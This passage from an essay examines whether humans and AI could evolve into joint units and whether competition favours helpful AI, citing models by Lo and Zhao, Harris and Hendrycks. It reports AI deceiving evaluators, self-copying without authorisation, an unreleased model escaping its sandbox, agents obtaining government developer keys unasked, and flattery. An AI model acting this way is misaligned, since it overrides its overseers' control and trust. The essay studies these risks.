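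Their early signs are evidence of influence and dependence, but not of reproduction. In a blog post, Bownds (2025) takes the article to suggest that competition between cultures could become competition between combinations of culture and AI. That could well happen, but a culture that spreads by displacing its neighbours is still in the same position as the grey squirrels.

### A partner that people made themselves

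The archaeon and the bacterium came from lineages that had long been separate, whereas people made AI. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) asks whether a lineage can create a new part and then merge with it. He calls such a transition "autogenic", meaning self-generated.

Cancer shows that a new lineage can begin inside an existing organism. A tumour that spreads between dogs started as one dog's cells and has since evolved for many generations as a separate population, though it remains a parasite. Experiments with microbes show that such a lineage can also become useful to the group. Mutant cells that at first exploited their neighbours ended up founding new groups, much as eggs and sperm produce new bodies, but no one has yet seen a tool make a similar change.

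Rainey describes three routes by which AI might affect human evolution. In the first, companies keep updating a central or widely distributed AI that has no offspring. Rainey puts today's language models in this category. Such a system could change which people do well, and perhaps which people have children, but it would not produce a lineage of human-AI composites. The second and third routes would produce such a lineage. In the second, AI systems begin to reproduce as lineages of their own and then form lasting partnerships with people. In the third, parents pass AI to their children, as in the 2023 example. Rainey considers this third route the clearest candidate for an autogenic transition.

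This seems to conflict with Lo and Zhao's view that AI lineages increasingly meet the conditions for natural selection. The disagreement is partly about what counts as reproduction. Lo and Zhao count the copies and successors that companies make, while Rainey sees repeated retraining as one system persisting and accumulating changes. This matters for whether AI evolves by itself, but less for whether humans and AI could become a single unit, because even if AI lineages are already evolving, a human-AI composite has offspring only when particular people and particular AI systems reproduce together.

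Companies might form evolutionary units with AI before families do. They already vary and compete, but they don't ordinarily have offspring. Suppose a delivery firm puts its routines, records, training methods and ways of making decisions into an AI system, then copies that system to another city and recruits new staff there. The new firm would resemble the original much as a young bee colony resembles its parent colony. Franchises already send a manual to each new branch, but an AI system could carry far more of the original firm's knowledge. Markets would then favour the combinations of people and AI that copied themselves most faithfully. Rainey expects such firms to hire, train and keep people according to how well they comply with the AI's routines.

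The Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) stresses that Rainey's paper explains how to recognise such a transition but does not predict one.

### Would the composite have a mind?

A unit of evolution need not think. A firm and its AI could reproduce as a whole without having any thoughts beyond those of the firm's staff and software. In *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, Shi (2026) therefore proposes a further requirement for a composite to count as a cognitive individual. The person and the AI would have to maintain a shared memory of events that both could use and revise over time.

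Shi describes five levels of integration between a person and an AI. At the first, the person could stop using the AI without changing how they think. At the second, the AI organises information, but the person still sets the goals and judges the results. This level is common today. At the third, which is now emerging, each side's next step regularly depends on what the other has just done. At the fourth, the pair's behaviour depends on their shared history, as it might with an agent that keeps long-term records. At the fifth, the two share a memory that takes part in the person's own thinking, but nobody has established that this level exists.

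A test of the fifth level might start with a disagreement between colleagues that one of them discussed with an assistant. If that person later remembered the disagreement differently, the assistant's record would have to change. What the assistant retrieved would also have to change how the person remembered it, and the record would have to affect the person's plans and feelings as well as their words. Shi adds that people must still be able to correct the record. Otherwise, an assistant that rewrote someone's memories could look like a well-integrated partner.

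Cognitive integration can also occur without evolutionary integration. A person and an AI might function as a single mind for sixty years without producing offspring that are also human-AI composites.

Researchers who write about "symbiogenesis", in which different organisms combine to create a new form of life, as the archaeon and the bacterium did, often discuss both kinds of union together. A working group at the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for research on complex systems, met on 17 and 18 September 2026 to ask whether the idea is useful for humans and AI. Its members included biologists, philosophers, computer scientists and a historian of science fiction, according to the institute's *Could humans live symbiotically with AI?* James Evans, one of the organisers, called the idea promising and said it offers a way to consider that AI "in some sense becomes part of us". The group is preparing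 a position paper, and some members are seeking money for research on human-AI "centaur" systems.

Google partly funded the meeting. Two of the four organisers, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Alice Guan, work there, and a third, Benjamin Bratton, is a visiting researcher. A week after the meeting, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) argued in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, an essay published by Google DeepMind, that AGI may arrive through societies of agents that can do more together than any single model. A company that sells AI has reason to like a theory in which AI becomes part of its users, though that does not make the theory wrong. So far the group has offered a framework rather than evidence of a transition, and a society of people and agents could be very capable without ever reproducing as a unit.

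### Why today's AI does not fit

Unlike mitochondria, which pass from parent to child, AI passes mostly between strangers. A company releases a model to millions of unrelated people at once and replaces it within months. If the company replaced its model every six months, a person would see 50 replacements by age 25.

Switching assistants breaks the inheritance on which the argument depends. Suppose that 1 per cent of people use a certain kind of assistant and have 10 per cent more children than everyone else. If every child kept a copy for life, the assistant's share would reach about 2.6 per cent after ten generations, or 250 years. But if a tenth of people switched each year to an assistant unrelated to the one they inherited, chosen from the same mix as everyone else's, only about 7 per cent of children would still have a descendant of their parents' assistant at 25. After 250 years the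 assistant's share would be 1.07 per cent, a smaller increase than a single advertising campaign could produce.

A similar problem applies to people and their gut microbes. Rainey notes that they would evolve as units if babies got microbes only from their mothers and never picked up any others. In practice, people exchange microbes all their lives. A partner that passes only from parent to child does well when its host has many children, but one that spreads between strangers can do well even if it harms its hosts. Today's AI spreads between strangers, so shared descent does little to make it good for its users.

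One reply is that people could replace the model and keep what it had learned about them. For example, a daughter might load her mother's records into each new assistant. That would preserve some inheritance, but a new model might use the same records differently. It would also be unclear what, apart from the records, had survived from the original partnership.

Even with perfect inheritance, selection would take centuries to have much effect on human genes. A transition within families would therefore require children to keep AI systems derived from their parents' for decades, and differences between families' systems would have to survive every update. A brain implant would change this only if children received one shaped by their parents' use. Companies could meet the conditions sooner because a firm can found another within a few years.

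### What would count as evidence

Researchers could begin by comparing the AI systems of parents and children with those of unrelated people of similar age, income and country. Similarity within families would be little evidence of inheritance if everyone bought the same product. Researchers would then have to show that inherited differences affected how many descendants each human-AI composite left. Swapping assistants between families could help separate the AI's effect from that of the family's genes, money and upbringing, though few parents would agree to it.

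The most convincing sign would be a feature that evolved because it helped the pair stay together. In the yeast, the fused plasmid was stable only after mutations disabled an enzyme. A human parallel might be AI systems that each worked only with members of one family and spread because those families had more descendants. A company that locks in its customers can produce a similar dependence without any evolution of composites, so researchers would need to trace the descent to tell the two apart.

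Partners in a completed evolutionary transition usually can't survive apart. *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality* describes this loss of independence as a hallmark of functional interdependence. If people lost the ability to survive without AI, that would be a very late warning of such a transition. Researchers could look for earlier signs among firms by checking whether new businesses resembled the one that supplied their AI system, and whether the firms that copied most faithfully became more common. They would have to exclude firms that merely imitated a successful rival or bought from the same supplier.

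### What fusion could do to its human part

The bacterium that became the mitochondrion lost most of its genes and came under the control of the nucleus. Rainey argues that people could end up in the same position, essential but subordinate. Creating AI would not protect them, because selection on composites of humans and AI favours the arrangement that produces the most composites, regardless of which part is in control. An AI that handled the information might be better placed to take control than the people who supplied its energy and raised the next generation.

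A shared fate would not end all conflict. Cancer cells still multiply at the body's expense, hundreds of millions of years after cells first formed bodies. Biology therefore offers limited support for Altman's hope that a merger would prevent conflict between two species. Cells suppress much of this conflict by policing one another, and in a human-AI composite, people might well be the ones policed.

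Agüera y Arcas is more optimistic. At a Long Now Foundation (2026) event, he argued that giving up some individual capability to become interdependent helps the collective flourish in the long run. The writer Baratunde Thurston did not deny this, but asked who controls the loss of capabilities and agency. Unlike cells in a body, people have plans for their own futures that the larger whole can frustrate, so the success of the whole does not reliably show how well its human members are living.

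Mitochondria have been extremely successful in evolutionary terms, since they live in almost every complex cell on Earth and those cells would die without them. Fusion could similarly benefit both people and AI so much that neither could give it up, and still take away people's power to change the arrangement. Rainey's inheritance law would at least give people a clear moment to refuse. Fusion through companies needs no such law, and a firm that copied its AI system to another city might look like any other business opening a branch.

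## Would competition among AI systems favour those that help people?

If people and AI do not fuse into one evolutionary unit, they remain two populations, and companies will keep copying some AI systems and dropping others. This competition might favour systems that help people, since people pay for the copies, but several researchers expect it to favour systems that don't.

### The case for pessimism

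Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that the most successful AI systems will probably be selfish, meaning that they will behave in ways that spread their own kind at others' expense, whether or not they intend to. A cuckoo is selfish in this sense because it lays its eggs in other birds' nests, which leaves it free to find food and lay more eggs.

Hendrycks expects that even if some developers build AI that puts people first, less scrupulous developers will outcompete them. For example, suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and a rival tells its agent not to get caught. The rival's agent may seldom break the law, but it has more options and will sometimes do better. Other companies then copy the rival. A system that only appears useful can also spread. After months without visible mistakes, companies drop their human checks to save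 money, and firms that keep the checks lose business.

Hendrycks also gives a less gloomy example, web browsers, which likewise vary, compete and copy one another. Users abandoned Internet Explorer as more and more pages failed to work in it, and Microsoft now builds Edge on the same technology as Google's Chrome. Competition gave people better browsers because users could see which ones worked and easily switch. They would find it much harder to tell which of two AI agents had secretly broken the law.

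*Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, April 2026) distinguishes two settings in which AI might evolve. In the "breeder" scenario, people set the criteria and control which systems reproduce. In the "ecosystem" scenario, selection arises in an open environment that nobody controls. AI could be dangerous there without human-level intelligence, just as the rabies virus, though very simple, manipulates the mammals it infects. AI and people also use some of the same resources, so a system that copied itself efficiently would eventually divert some that people need to survive.

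Breeding AI may be riskier than breeding animals, according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, in which Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, describes the paper. Thousands of years of breeding made farm animals easier to control, but developers select AI for intelligence, which could make it better at deceiving people and escaping. Imperfect control also most strongly favours the AI systems that can evade it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

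The philosopher Maarten Boudry agrees that AI reproducing without supervision could be very dangerous, but thinks it is further off. In his Quillette article *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), he draws on earlier work with Simon Friederich that compares today's AI to domesticated animals. People with foresight choose which systems to copy, and can choose docile, obedient ones. Boudry and Friederich argue that under these conditions even a ruthless market need not favour selfishness.

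Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answer that breeders can judge a complex AI system only by its behaviour, so their tests may miss a rare but catastrophic failure. They also cite research in which AI systems copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce this ability, but it could let AI move from the breeder scenario into the ecosystem one. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, add that regulators would need a measurable way to tell when a system can evolve enough to need special controls.

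Boudry's argument shows that people could select for helpful AI, but not that they will. Lo and Zhao's model can be used to examine how well people would have to recognise which systems help them, and how much AI would have to depend on people, for that to happen.

### How helping people could pay

Lo and Zhao count AI instances by computing power. One instance is the computing power needed to run one copy of a reference model, so a larger model counts as several. An AI generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which lasts about three months to a year. In each generation, an instance is either aligned, using part of its resources for a service to people such as public health, or self-directed, using all of them to produce more instances. Lineages differ in the share of their instances that are aligned, and their successors inherit that share.

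In a normal generation, self-directed instances multiply faster than those that help people. Occasionally a shock hits every instance in a lineage at once, for example a flaw in their shared weights, a failure of the energy supply or a coordinated shutdown. The only instances that remain afterwards are those that people restore and those the lineage can restore by itself. People can choose to restore the instances that helped them.

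Competition favours AI systems that help people only if people preferentially restore aligned instances, because rival lineages share any general benefit without contributing to it. Lo and Zhao prove that if people restore aligned and self-directed instances equally often, selection favours zero alignment.

Targeted restoration can reverse this result. Suppose that people restore only aligned instances, that lineages cannot restore any instances themselves, and that helping uses 5 per cent of an instance's resources. A lineage in which 40 per cent of instances are aligned then grows 2 per cent more slowly in each normal generation than a wholly self-directed rival. After 49 normal generations, it is 37 per cent as large as it would have been without helping (0.98^49 ≈ 0.37). When a shock then comes, people restore the lineage's aligned instances, while the rival disappears.

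Alignment works like insurance here. An aligned lineage gives up a little growth in most generations but loses less in bad ones. Because growth compounds, one near-total loss can outweigh many small gains. No planning is needed for alignment to spread, because lineages without it eventually die out.

### How much help does selection favour?

In the version of the model where people offer restoration but no other reward, the share of aligned instances that gives a lineage the fastest long-run growth is

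share = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/*r* − (1 − *p*)(*hA*/*hH*)/*r*.

The formula applies when *s* is above one half. If the result is below 0, the share is 0, and if it is above 1, the share is 1.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Chance of a shock in each AI generation | 0.02 |
| *c* | Fraction of its resources that an aligned instance spends on people | 0.05 |
| *s* | Targeting accuracy: the chance that people restore an aligned instance. They restore a self-directed one with chance 1 − *s* | 0.9 |
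| *r* | The difference between those two chances, 2*s* − 1 | 0.8 |
| *hA* | Instances that the lineage restores by itself after a shock, for each one it had | A tenth of *hH* |
| *hH* | Instances that people add for each one they choose to restore | Only the ratio *hA*/*hH* matters |

Lo and Zhao call the first term the hedge. It is the value of alignment as insurance, which rises when shocks are common and falls when helping takes a lot of resources. The second term, leakage, covers the self-directed instances that people restore by mistake and that get the protection without helping. The third, substitution, covers what the lineage can restore without people.

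With the values in the table, the hedge is 0.02/0.05 = 0.40. Leakage is 0.98 × 0.1/0.8, or about 0.12, and substitution happens to have the same value. Selection therefore favours a lineage in which about 15.5 per cent of instances are aligned.

This share is fragile. It would fall to zero if targeting accuracy dropped from 0.9 to about 0.83, or if the lineage's own restoration capacity rose from 10 to about 23 per cent of the human capacity. Above about 41 per cent, the share would be zero even with perfect targeting. If shocks became half as common, the hedge would shrink to 0.20 and the share would again be zero, so making AI more reliable could remove the advantage of helping people. But if helping used 2 per cent of an instance's resources instead of 5, the share would be about three-quarters.

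Rewards in normal times can have a much larger effect than rescue after a shock. If people give the instances they favour extra resources worth 3 per cent of a normal generation's growth, with the same accuracy of 0.9, the selected share rises from 0.155 to about 0.53. At 6.25 per cent, the extra reward fully offsets the cost of helping (0.8 × 0.0625 = 0.05), and selection favours complete alignment however rare shocks are, as long as some occur. Lo and Zhao compare this condition to Hamilton's rule, which says that selection favours helping when relatedness times benefit exceeds cost. Here, targeting takes the place of relatedness.

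Customers and investors already reward AI systems, so relying on their choices may be the more practical way to favour helpful ones. But they reward what they like, which may not be what helps them. Users who tried OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o tended to like it, and in the theoretical model's terms, rewarding such an update is poor targeting.

### Would it be enough for people?

An AI population can go on helping people a little while doing them more harm than good. Lo and Zhao describe this with an equation for human population growth in each human generation, which in simpler notation is

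human growth = *g* + *E* × [*f* × *b* − (1 − *f*) × *d*].

Here *g* is how fast the human population would grow without AI, *f* is the aligned share, *b* is the benefit of aligned activity, and *d* is the harm of self-directed activity. Exposure, *E*, is how strongly AI affects people, and it rises with the number of AI instances per person.

If benefit and harm are equal and exposure can rise without limit, at least half of AI behaviour has to be aligned to keep the human population from eventually shrinking. With a share of 0.155, the term in brackets is negative (0.155 − 0.845 = −0.69 times the harm). Human growth outweighs this at first, but the population starts to shrink as AI multiplies. Better targeting alone could not prevent the decline, because with these shocks and costs the aligned share can't exceed 0.40, which is still below half, even if people never make a mistake and AI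 can restore nothing.

The required share depends heavily on how much good a unit of aligned activity does people and how much harm a unit of self-directed activity does them. An aligned share of 0.155 would be enough if the good were about five and a half times the harm. It might also be enough if AI's influence on people levelled off before it cancelled out their own growth. Nobody has measured either effect.

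To see how often the favoured share would be enough, Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 combinations of values from illustrative ranges, assuming that AI could not restore itself. Selection favoured some alignment in 7.9 per cent of the combinations and enough alignment in 2.4 per cent. A reward worth 20 per cent of normal growth raised the share with enough alignment to 36.4 per cent. When they chose more favourable ranges for shocks, costs, targeting and the required share, it rose to 99.7 per cent. These percentages mainly show that the model's outcome depends on several quantities being favourable together, and they are not probabilities of survival.

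The outcome of a shortfall depends on whether AI still needs people. If AI can outgrow people without their help, the human population declines towards zero. But if AI can't restore itself at all, a shrinking human population can restore fewer AI instances after each shock. In one simulation, AI multiplied and people declined until the AI population collapsed. People then recovered and the cycle began again. AI's dependence on people kept them from extinction in this simulation, but didn't prevent long periods of decline.

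Luck can also decide the outcome. Lo and Zhao simulated a case in which a larger human population could restore more AI, which made alignment more worthwhile and helped the human population grow further. In one run, five shocks in the first human generation held AI back long enough for alignment to reach the required share, and people thrived. Another run started from identical conditions but had only one shock in that generation, so AI multiplied too soon and people declined. Alignment reached the required share within ten human generations in 52 per cent of 1,000 runs.

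### How AI could stop needing the help

A lineage can protect itself from shocks by helping people who will restore it, or by building its own backups, repair systems and energy supply. Selection favours whichever takes fewer resources. In the worked example, helping takes 5 per cent of an instance's resources and raises its chance of rescue by 80 percentage points. If a lineage could get equally good protection from its own systems for 4 per cent, the selected aligned share would drop straight to zero rather than decline gradually, because each unit of resources would give more protection when used for backups.

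Alignment could also disappear because the AI population grows, even if technology does not improve. If people can restore only a fixed number of instances, a growing AI population gets less human help per instance, while its ability to restore itself stays the same. In the example, growth by a factor of about 2.3 would be enough for alignment to disappear. If AI can keep growing without human help, the loss is permanent. Otherwise, later shocks can reduce the AI population and make human help valuable again. Population growth does not dilute every kind of repair, since one software patch can restore a million copies as easily as ten.

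People could also lose the ability to help. Being able to manage without AI is a disadvantage in normal times and an advantage when AI fails, so Lo and Zhao apply the same arithmetic to people. In their simplest case, only independent people have children during a failure. If independence reduces normal reproduction by 30 per cent and the chance of a failure is 6 per cent per human generation, selection favours 20 per cent independence (0.06/0.30). This share falls as AI becomes more reliable. Real failures are seldom so drastic, and people pass on skills by teaching rather than through genes. But deskilling follows the same pattern, since people have little reason to practise a task that a machine nearly always gets right.

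### Who would do the checking?

Checking which AI systems help people takes time and money. If the benefits reach everyone, people who don't check enjoy them without spending either. Economists call such a benefit a public good. In Lo and Zhao's model, people who check then have fewer descendants than those who don't, so checking dies out and alignment disappears.

Checking can survive if those who do it receive some extra benefit, but only if enough people take part. Suppose people who check choose correctly 95 per cent of the time and everyone else guesses. About 73 per cent of people would then have to check to reach the accuracy of 0.83 in the worked example. Below that level, selection favours no alignment, so the remaining checkers gain nothing by checking. Above it, each additional checker makes alignment more common and checking more worthwhile.

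This part of the model is the least realistic. It treats checking as a trait that parents pass to children, so checking would take many human generations to spread or disappear. People can change their habits much faster, and they often pay for public goods through taxes. A public body could test AI systems for everyone, as agencies already do for medicines. Society would then need to keep that body accurate and funded, but wouldn't need 73 per cent of the population to evaluate AI.

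People could instead directly control which systems companies copy. However, Lo and Zhao find that such control can favour systems that only look helpful or that evade the control, and that its effects may fade once the control ends.

### Other ways to model the relationship

Other models start from the relationship between people and AI rather than from competition among AI lineages. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) describes humans and AI as coupled systems that support each other, with people needing AI for memory, prediction and action, and AI needing people for training data, among other things. It proves, for a simplified version of its equations, that stronger mutual support raises the equilibrium level of both.

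In a toy version of the theory, people and AI would each reach a level of 1 alone, and each also gains *w* times the other's level. Both settle at 1/(1 − *w*), which is 1.25 if *w* is 0.2 and 2 if *w* is 0.5. The theory also predicts that too little governance could allow domination or collapse, while too much could hold back development.

In the toy version *w* is fixed, so the calculation shows that mutual support is good for both sides but not that it will last. An AI lineage that took the support and gave none back might outcompete the others, and *w* would then fall. Lo and Zhao's model suits the question of competition better because it lets lineages differ in how much they help.

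Evolutionary game theory also models competition between behaviours. Doreswamy and Horstmanshof (2025), in *Serious Games*, apply three of its standard games to people and AI. In Hawk-Dove, players contest a resource. Hawks fight for it, while doves share it with other doves and give way to hawks. If the resource is worth 2 and losing a fight costs 10, the stable mixture is one-fifth hawks, because with any more, hawks would fight each other so often that doves would do better. Doreswamy and Horstmanshof conclude that the game predicts a balance between aggressive and peaceful strategies that depends on the cost of conflict.

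That balance is a weak basis for optimism about people and AI. It applies when all players come from one population and can't tell each other apart. When two distinguishable populations meet, the standard result is that the mixture is unstable and one side ends up playing hawk while the other plays dove. A side that can restore itself from backups also has less to lose by playing hawk.

The iterated Prisoner's Dilemma gives more reason for hope. In a single round, each player does better by cheating, but cooperation can be the better strategy if the two expect to meet again and can remember what happened. People may use an assistant every day for years, which gives them many chances to reward or abandon it. However, the company may replace the model every few months, so the consequences of one model's behaviour would have to affect later models.

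In the War of Attrition, rivals continue a mutually harmful contest until one gives up. Doreswamy and Horstmanshof think this could lead to unequal outcomes, or to agreed conventions for sharing resources. They offer their paper's computer simulation as an illustration and call for tests against real evidence. The games are useful mainly for identifying the conditions under which cooperation would be worthwhile.

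All these models depend on people knowing what the AI they deal with is likely to do. Loewith (2025), in *Mutual Prediction in Human-AI Coevolution*, suggests that who can predict whom helps determine whether a relationship is cooperative, how stable it is and who holds power. People have generally predicted their domesticated animals, food plants and tools better than those could predict people, but AI may be the first exception. Loewith compares the two sides on a scale that runs from predicting by simple rules to a speculative ability to read minds.

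This hypothesis is untested, but it points to a weakness in targeting. A farmer can choose the gentler of two dogs because neither dog knows what the farmer is looking for. If an AI system can predict what its evaluators will check, its behaviour during the test may be a poor guide to its behaviour afterwards. Targeting accuracy could then fall even if people checked as carefully as before. But better prediction can also benefit people, since an assistant that can predict what its user needs can help more.

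### Where the comparison with organisms breaks down

Lo and Zhao treat AI instances as organisms that invest their resources in offspring. In practice, a company owns the instances, collects the revenue, and decides how many to run and what to restore after a failure. It will usually restore the model its customers pay for, whether or not that model benefits the public. Targeting accuracy then depends on how closely profit follows benefit to people. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that selection through such organisations could work differently from the process they model.

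The shocks are hypothetical too. Lo and Zhao found no record of the kind of failure they describe, in which every instance is lost unless someone restores it. Companies keep copies of their models' weights, so even a serious outage need not end a lineage. If shocks that severe almost never happen, the prospect of being restored gives AI systems little incentive to help people, and nearly all of the incentive has to come from rewards in normal times.

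The model also assumes that instances in a lineage behave independently, so that some help people while others don't. But copies of one AI model share weights and may all respond in the same way. Lo and Zhao show that if every instance in a lineage makes the same choice, selection favours either full alignment or none. In the worked example it favours none, because full alignment adds 0.032 to the average logarithm of growth by softening shocks (0.02 × ln 5) but subtracts 0.050 by reducing growth in normal times. A real lineage probably falls between independent and identical behaviour, since copies of one model do different jobs for different customers.

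The model's two kinds of behaviour don't cover all the ways AI affects people. An assistant that helps a doctor find a tumour may both earn its company money and help the patient, so helping may not put the lineage at a disadvantage. Competition would then favour it without any extra support. An app that keeps people scrolling also earns money, but leaves them worse off. Many systems help some users and harm others. The model's aligned action is the hard case in between, a service that benefits people but that the market doesn't fully pay for.

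Population growth is also a poor measure of human benefit. Birth rates are falling in many rich countries, although people there live longer and better than their grandparents did. A population living in McCoy's zoo, meanwhile, might grow. Lo and Zhao's equation covers whether people survive alongside AI in large numbers, but not whether they keep their abilities or their say in how things are run.

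Even if every assumption held, the selection that Lo and Zhao describe could be slow. In the worked example, a lineage with the best aligned share outgrows a wholly self-directed one by only about 0.2 per cent per AI generation on average. It would typically take about 340 generations to double in size relative to its rival, or 170 years at two generations a year. In their simulations, AI populations took a median of 600 to 2,200 generations to come close to the favoured share, and developers could redesign AI hundreds of times before then.

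Hendrycks imagines AI systems that modify themselves hundreds or thousands of times an hour, which would make selection much faster. But each generation would also be less likely to experience a shock. With two generations a year, a 2 per cent chance per generation means a shock about every 25 years. If shocks were still that far apart but a generation lasted only a month, the chance would fall to about 0.3 per cent. Selection would then favour zero alignment unless the disadvantage of helping in each generation also shrank.

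Dog breeders can choose which animals to mate, but they can't write a puppy's genes. AI developers have more control, since they can change the training data or correct a fault in the next model. That control supports Boudry's comparison with domestication. But developers don't fully understand how a model's weights produce its behaviour, and as AI takes over more of the design, they may have less control over what the next model inherits.

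*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) examines what happens when AI systems design their own successors. People decide how much computing power each system's successors receive but don't choose their designs. Because a self-designing system can produce a successor quite unlike itself, Harris replaces the small, random mutations of biological evolution with a branching tree of possible programs.

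Harris finds that the systems that do best at first need not win. A system's long-run success depends on how well its descendants can design further descendants. Average fitness, meaning the computing power people allocate to a system, can even decline over time. But if fitness has an upper limit and every system has at least some minimum chance of starting a line of near-identical copies, average fitness approaches the highest level the descendants can reach.

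But people may not benefit from high fitness. Suppose evaluators give one system a score of 80, which matches its usefulness, and another a score of 85. The second system's usefulness is only 75, but it deceives them into adding 10. They give it more computing power, and the next generation inherits both its usefulness and its ability to deceive. Harris proves that when usefulness and deception add to fitness in this way, evolution selects for both, so developers who believed they were breeding only for helpfulness would also be breeding for deception.

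Harris suggests basing reproduction on performance in a well-defined computational task rather than on human judgement. A system can't persuade a program that checks a proof to accept a wrong one, although it might find a flaw in the program. This approach works best where the right answer is clear. It is harder to design a task that measures whether an AI system has left a patient, a pupil or a town better off, so people who want AI that helps them will still have to judge some of its work themselves.

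## Why is a cooperative path hard to coordinate?

In the evolutionary models, AI keeps helping people only if enough of them reward it for helping, which no single person or company can bring about alone. A company that slows down to make its models safer may lose customers to one that doesn't. An employer that keeps its staff in practice pays for skills that other employers will use. And if AI systems come to have lasting goals of their own, they and people will have no way to make binding promises to each other. Companies and governments would have to deal with the race between AI companies, while employers, professions and voters would have to deal with delegation to AI, and legislatures and courts with any bargain between people and AI.

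### A race that neither company wants

Suppose two companies, A and B, are developing the same kind of AI for a market worth 100. Each can race or hold back. If they make the same choice, they split the market evenly, and if only one races, it takes 80. But each company that races adds a 10 per cent chance of a disaster that would cost A and B 100 each, an expected loss of 10 apiece.

| | B holds back | B races |
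|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 50 each | A gets 10, B gets 70 |
| **A races** | A gets 70, B gets 10 | 30 each |

If B holds back, A gets 70 by racing and 50 by holding back. If B races, A gets 30 by racing and 10 by holding back. The same is true for B, so each company does better by racing whatever the other does. Both race and get 30 each, when they could have had 50 each by holding back. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma again, and it arises because a company that races keeps the extra 30 of market share but bears only half of the 20 in expected losses it causes. The table leaves out the public, who could lose far more than either company.

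If both companies fear a disaster enough, they can both hold back without any agreement. Suppose each would lose 400 in a disaster. Racing earns a company 30 but adds 40 to its expected loss, so neither races. Racing is worthwhile only if the loss from a disaster is below 300. But if only A believes the loss would exceed 300, A holds back, B races and takes most of the market, and half of the danger remains.

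Repetition can help too. Suppose the companies face this choice many times, and each holds back until the other races, then races in every later round. A company that cheats gains 20 at once and loses 20 in every later round. Holding back is worthwhile if the chance of another round is at least 50 per cent. If cheating can go undetected for four rounds, the chance has to be at least 84 per cent. Repetition may help less with AI, because a company that expects to build superintelligence first may not expect its rival to get another round.

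The remaining remedy is inspection backed by a penalty. A company always gains 20 more by racing than by holding back, so if inspectors catch 80 per cent of cheats, any fine above 25 deters cheating. Inspection without a fine deters nobody in a single round, though it helps companies that meet repeatedly notice cheating sooner.

### What the companies did in 2026

OpenAI twice stopped training on its own. In August it paused work on its most advanced models and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. It paused again in September. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company had been reviewing agents that searched federal websites over the summer and did things nobody asked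 for, such as finding developer keys to Department of Education data. That pause ended on 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). An incident gives a company a reason to stop regardless of what its rivals do, but both pauses were short, and a short pause gives up little of the market.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the whole industry to slow down in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed by that night. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips to most of the competitors, had dissented two days earlier. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was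 ahead at the time and questions whether the industry should police itself. A slowdown that preserves the current ranking benefits whoever is ahead, so the others have reason to distrust it.

Six days after the essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow the improvement of their competing products. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the complaint relies almost entirely on executives' public statements. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow waiver from antitrust law, which forbids competitors to agree not to compete. The plaintiffs cite that remark as evidence that the companies knew the risk, and Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption as evidence of intent. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

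An agreement between the companies would let them escape the dilemma, which is also why it is suspect under antitrust law. When two bakeries compete hard on price, they both earn less and their customers gain, so the law is designed to keep them competing. AI is different if racing endangers the customers as well. But a pact to protect the public could have the same terms as a pact to protect profits, so a court may find it hard to tell which one it is looking at. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse and want a different structure for safety talks.

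Companies can also slow down separately and hope that others follow. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help improve later ones. It had also delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training on text, by at least six weeks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) notes that Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, and interprets Anthropic's shorter wait as a sign of investor pressure. Anthropic had just gone public, and its shares had fallen below their initial price the previous week.

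In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much time such measures would gain.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days' wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days' wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

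These are medians with wide uncertainty, and they assume that the wait applies throughout the period of fastest progress. In the same model, delaying one pretraining run by six weeks causes an overall delay of only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in fog near the Grand Canyon, and Anthropic's 14-day wait to slowing down to 85. If six more generations of models separate the start of self-improvement from the danger, 14-day waits would add up to at most 84 days. Lifland's estimates are lower still, perhaps because the older models keep working while the new one is held back. But a rival can easily copy a small public commitment, and if several did, Anthropic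 could lengthen its own wait without falling behind.

### A speed limit that everyone can measure

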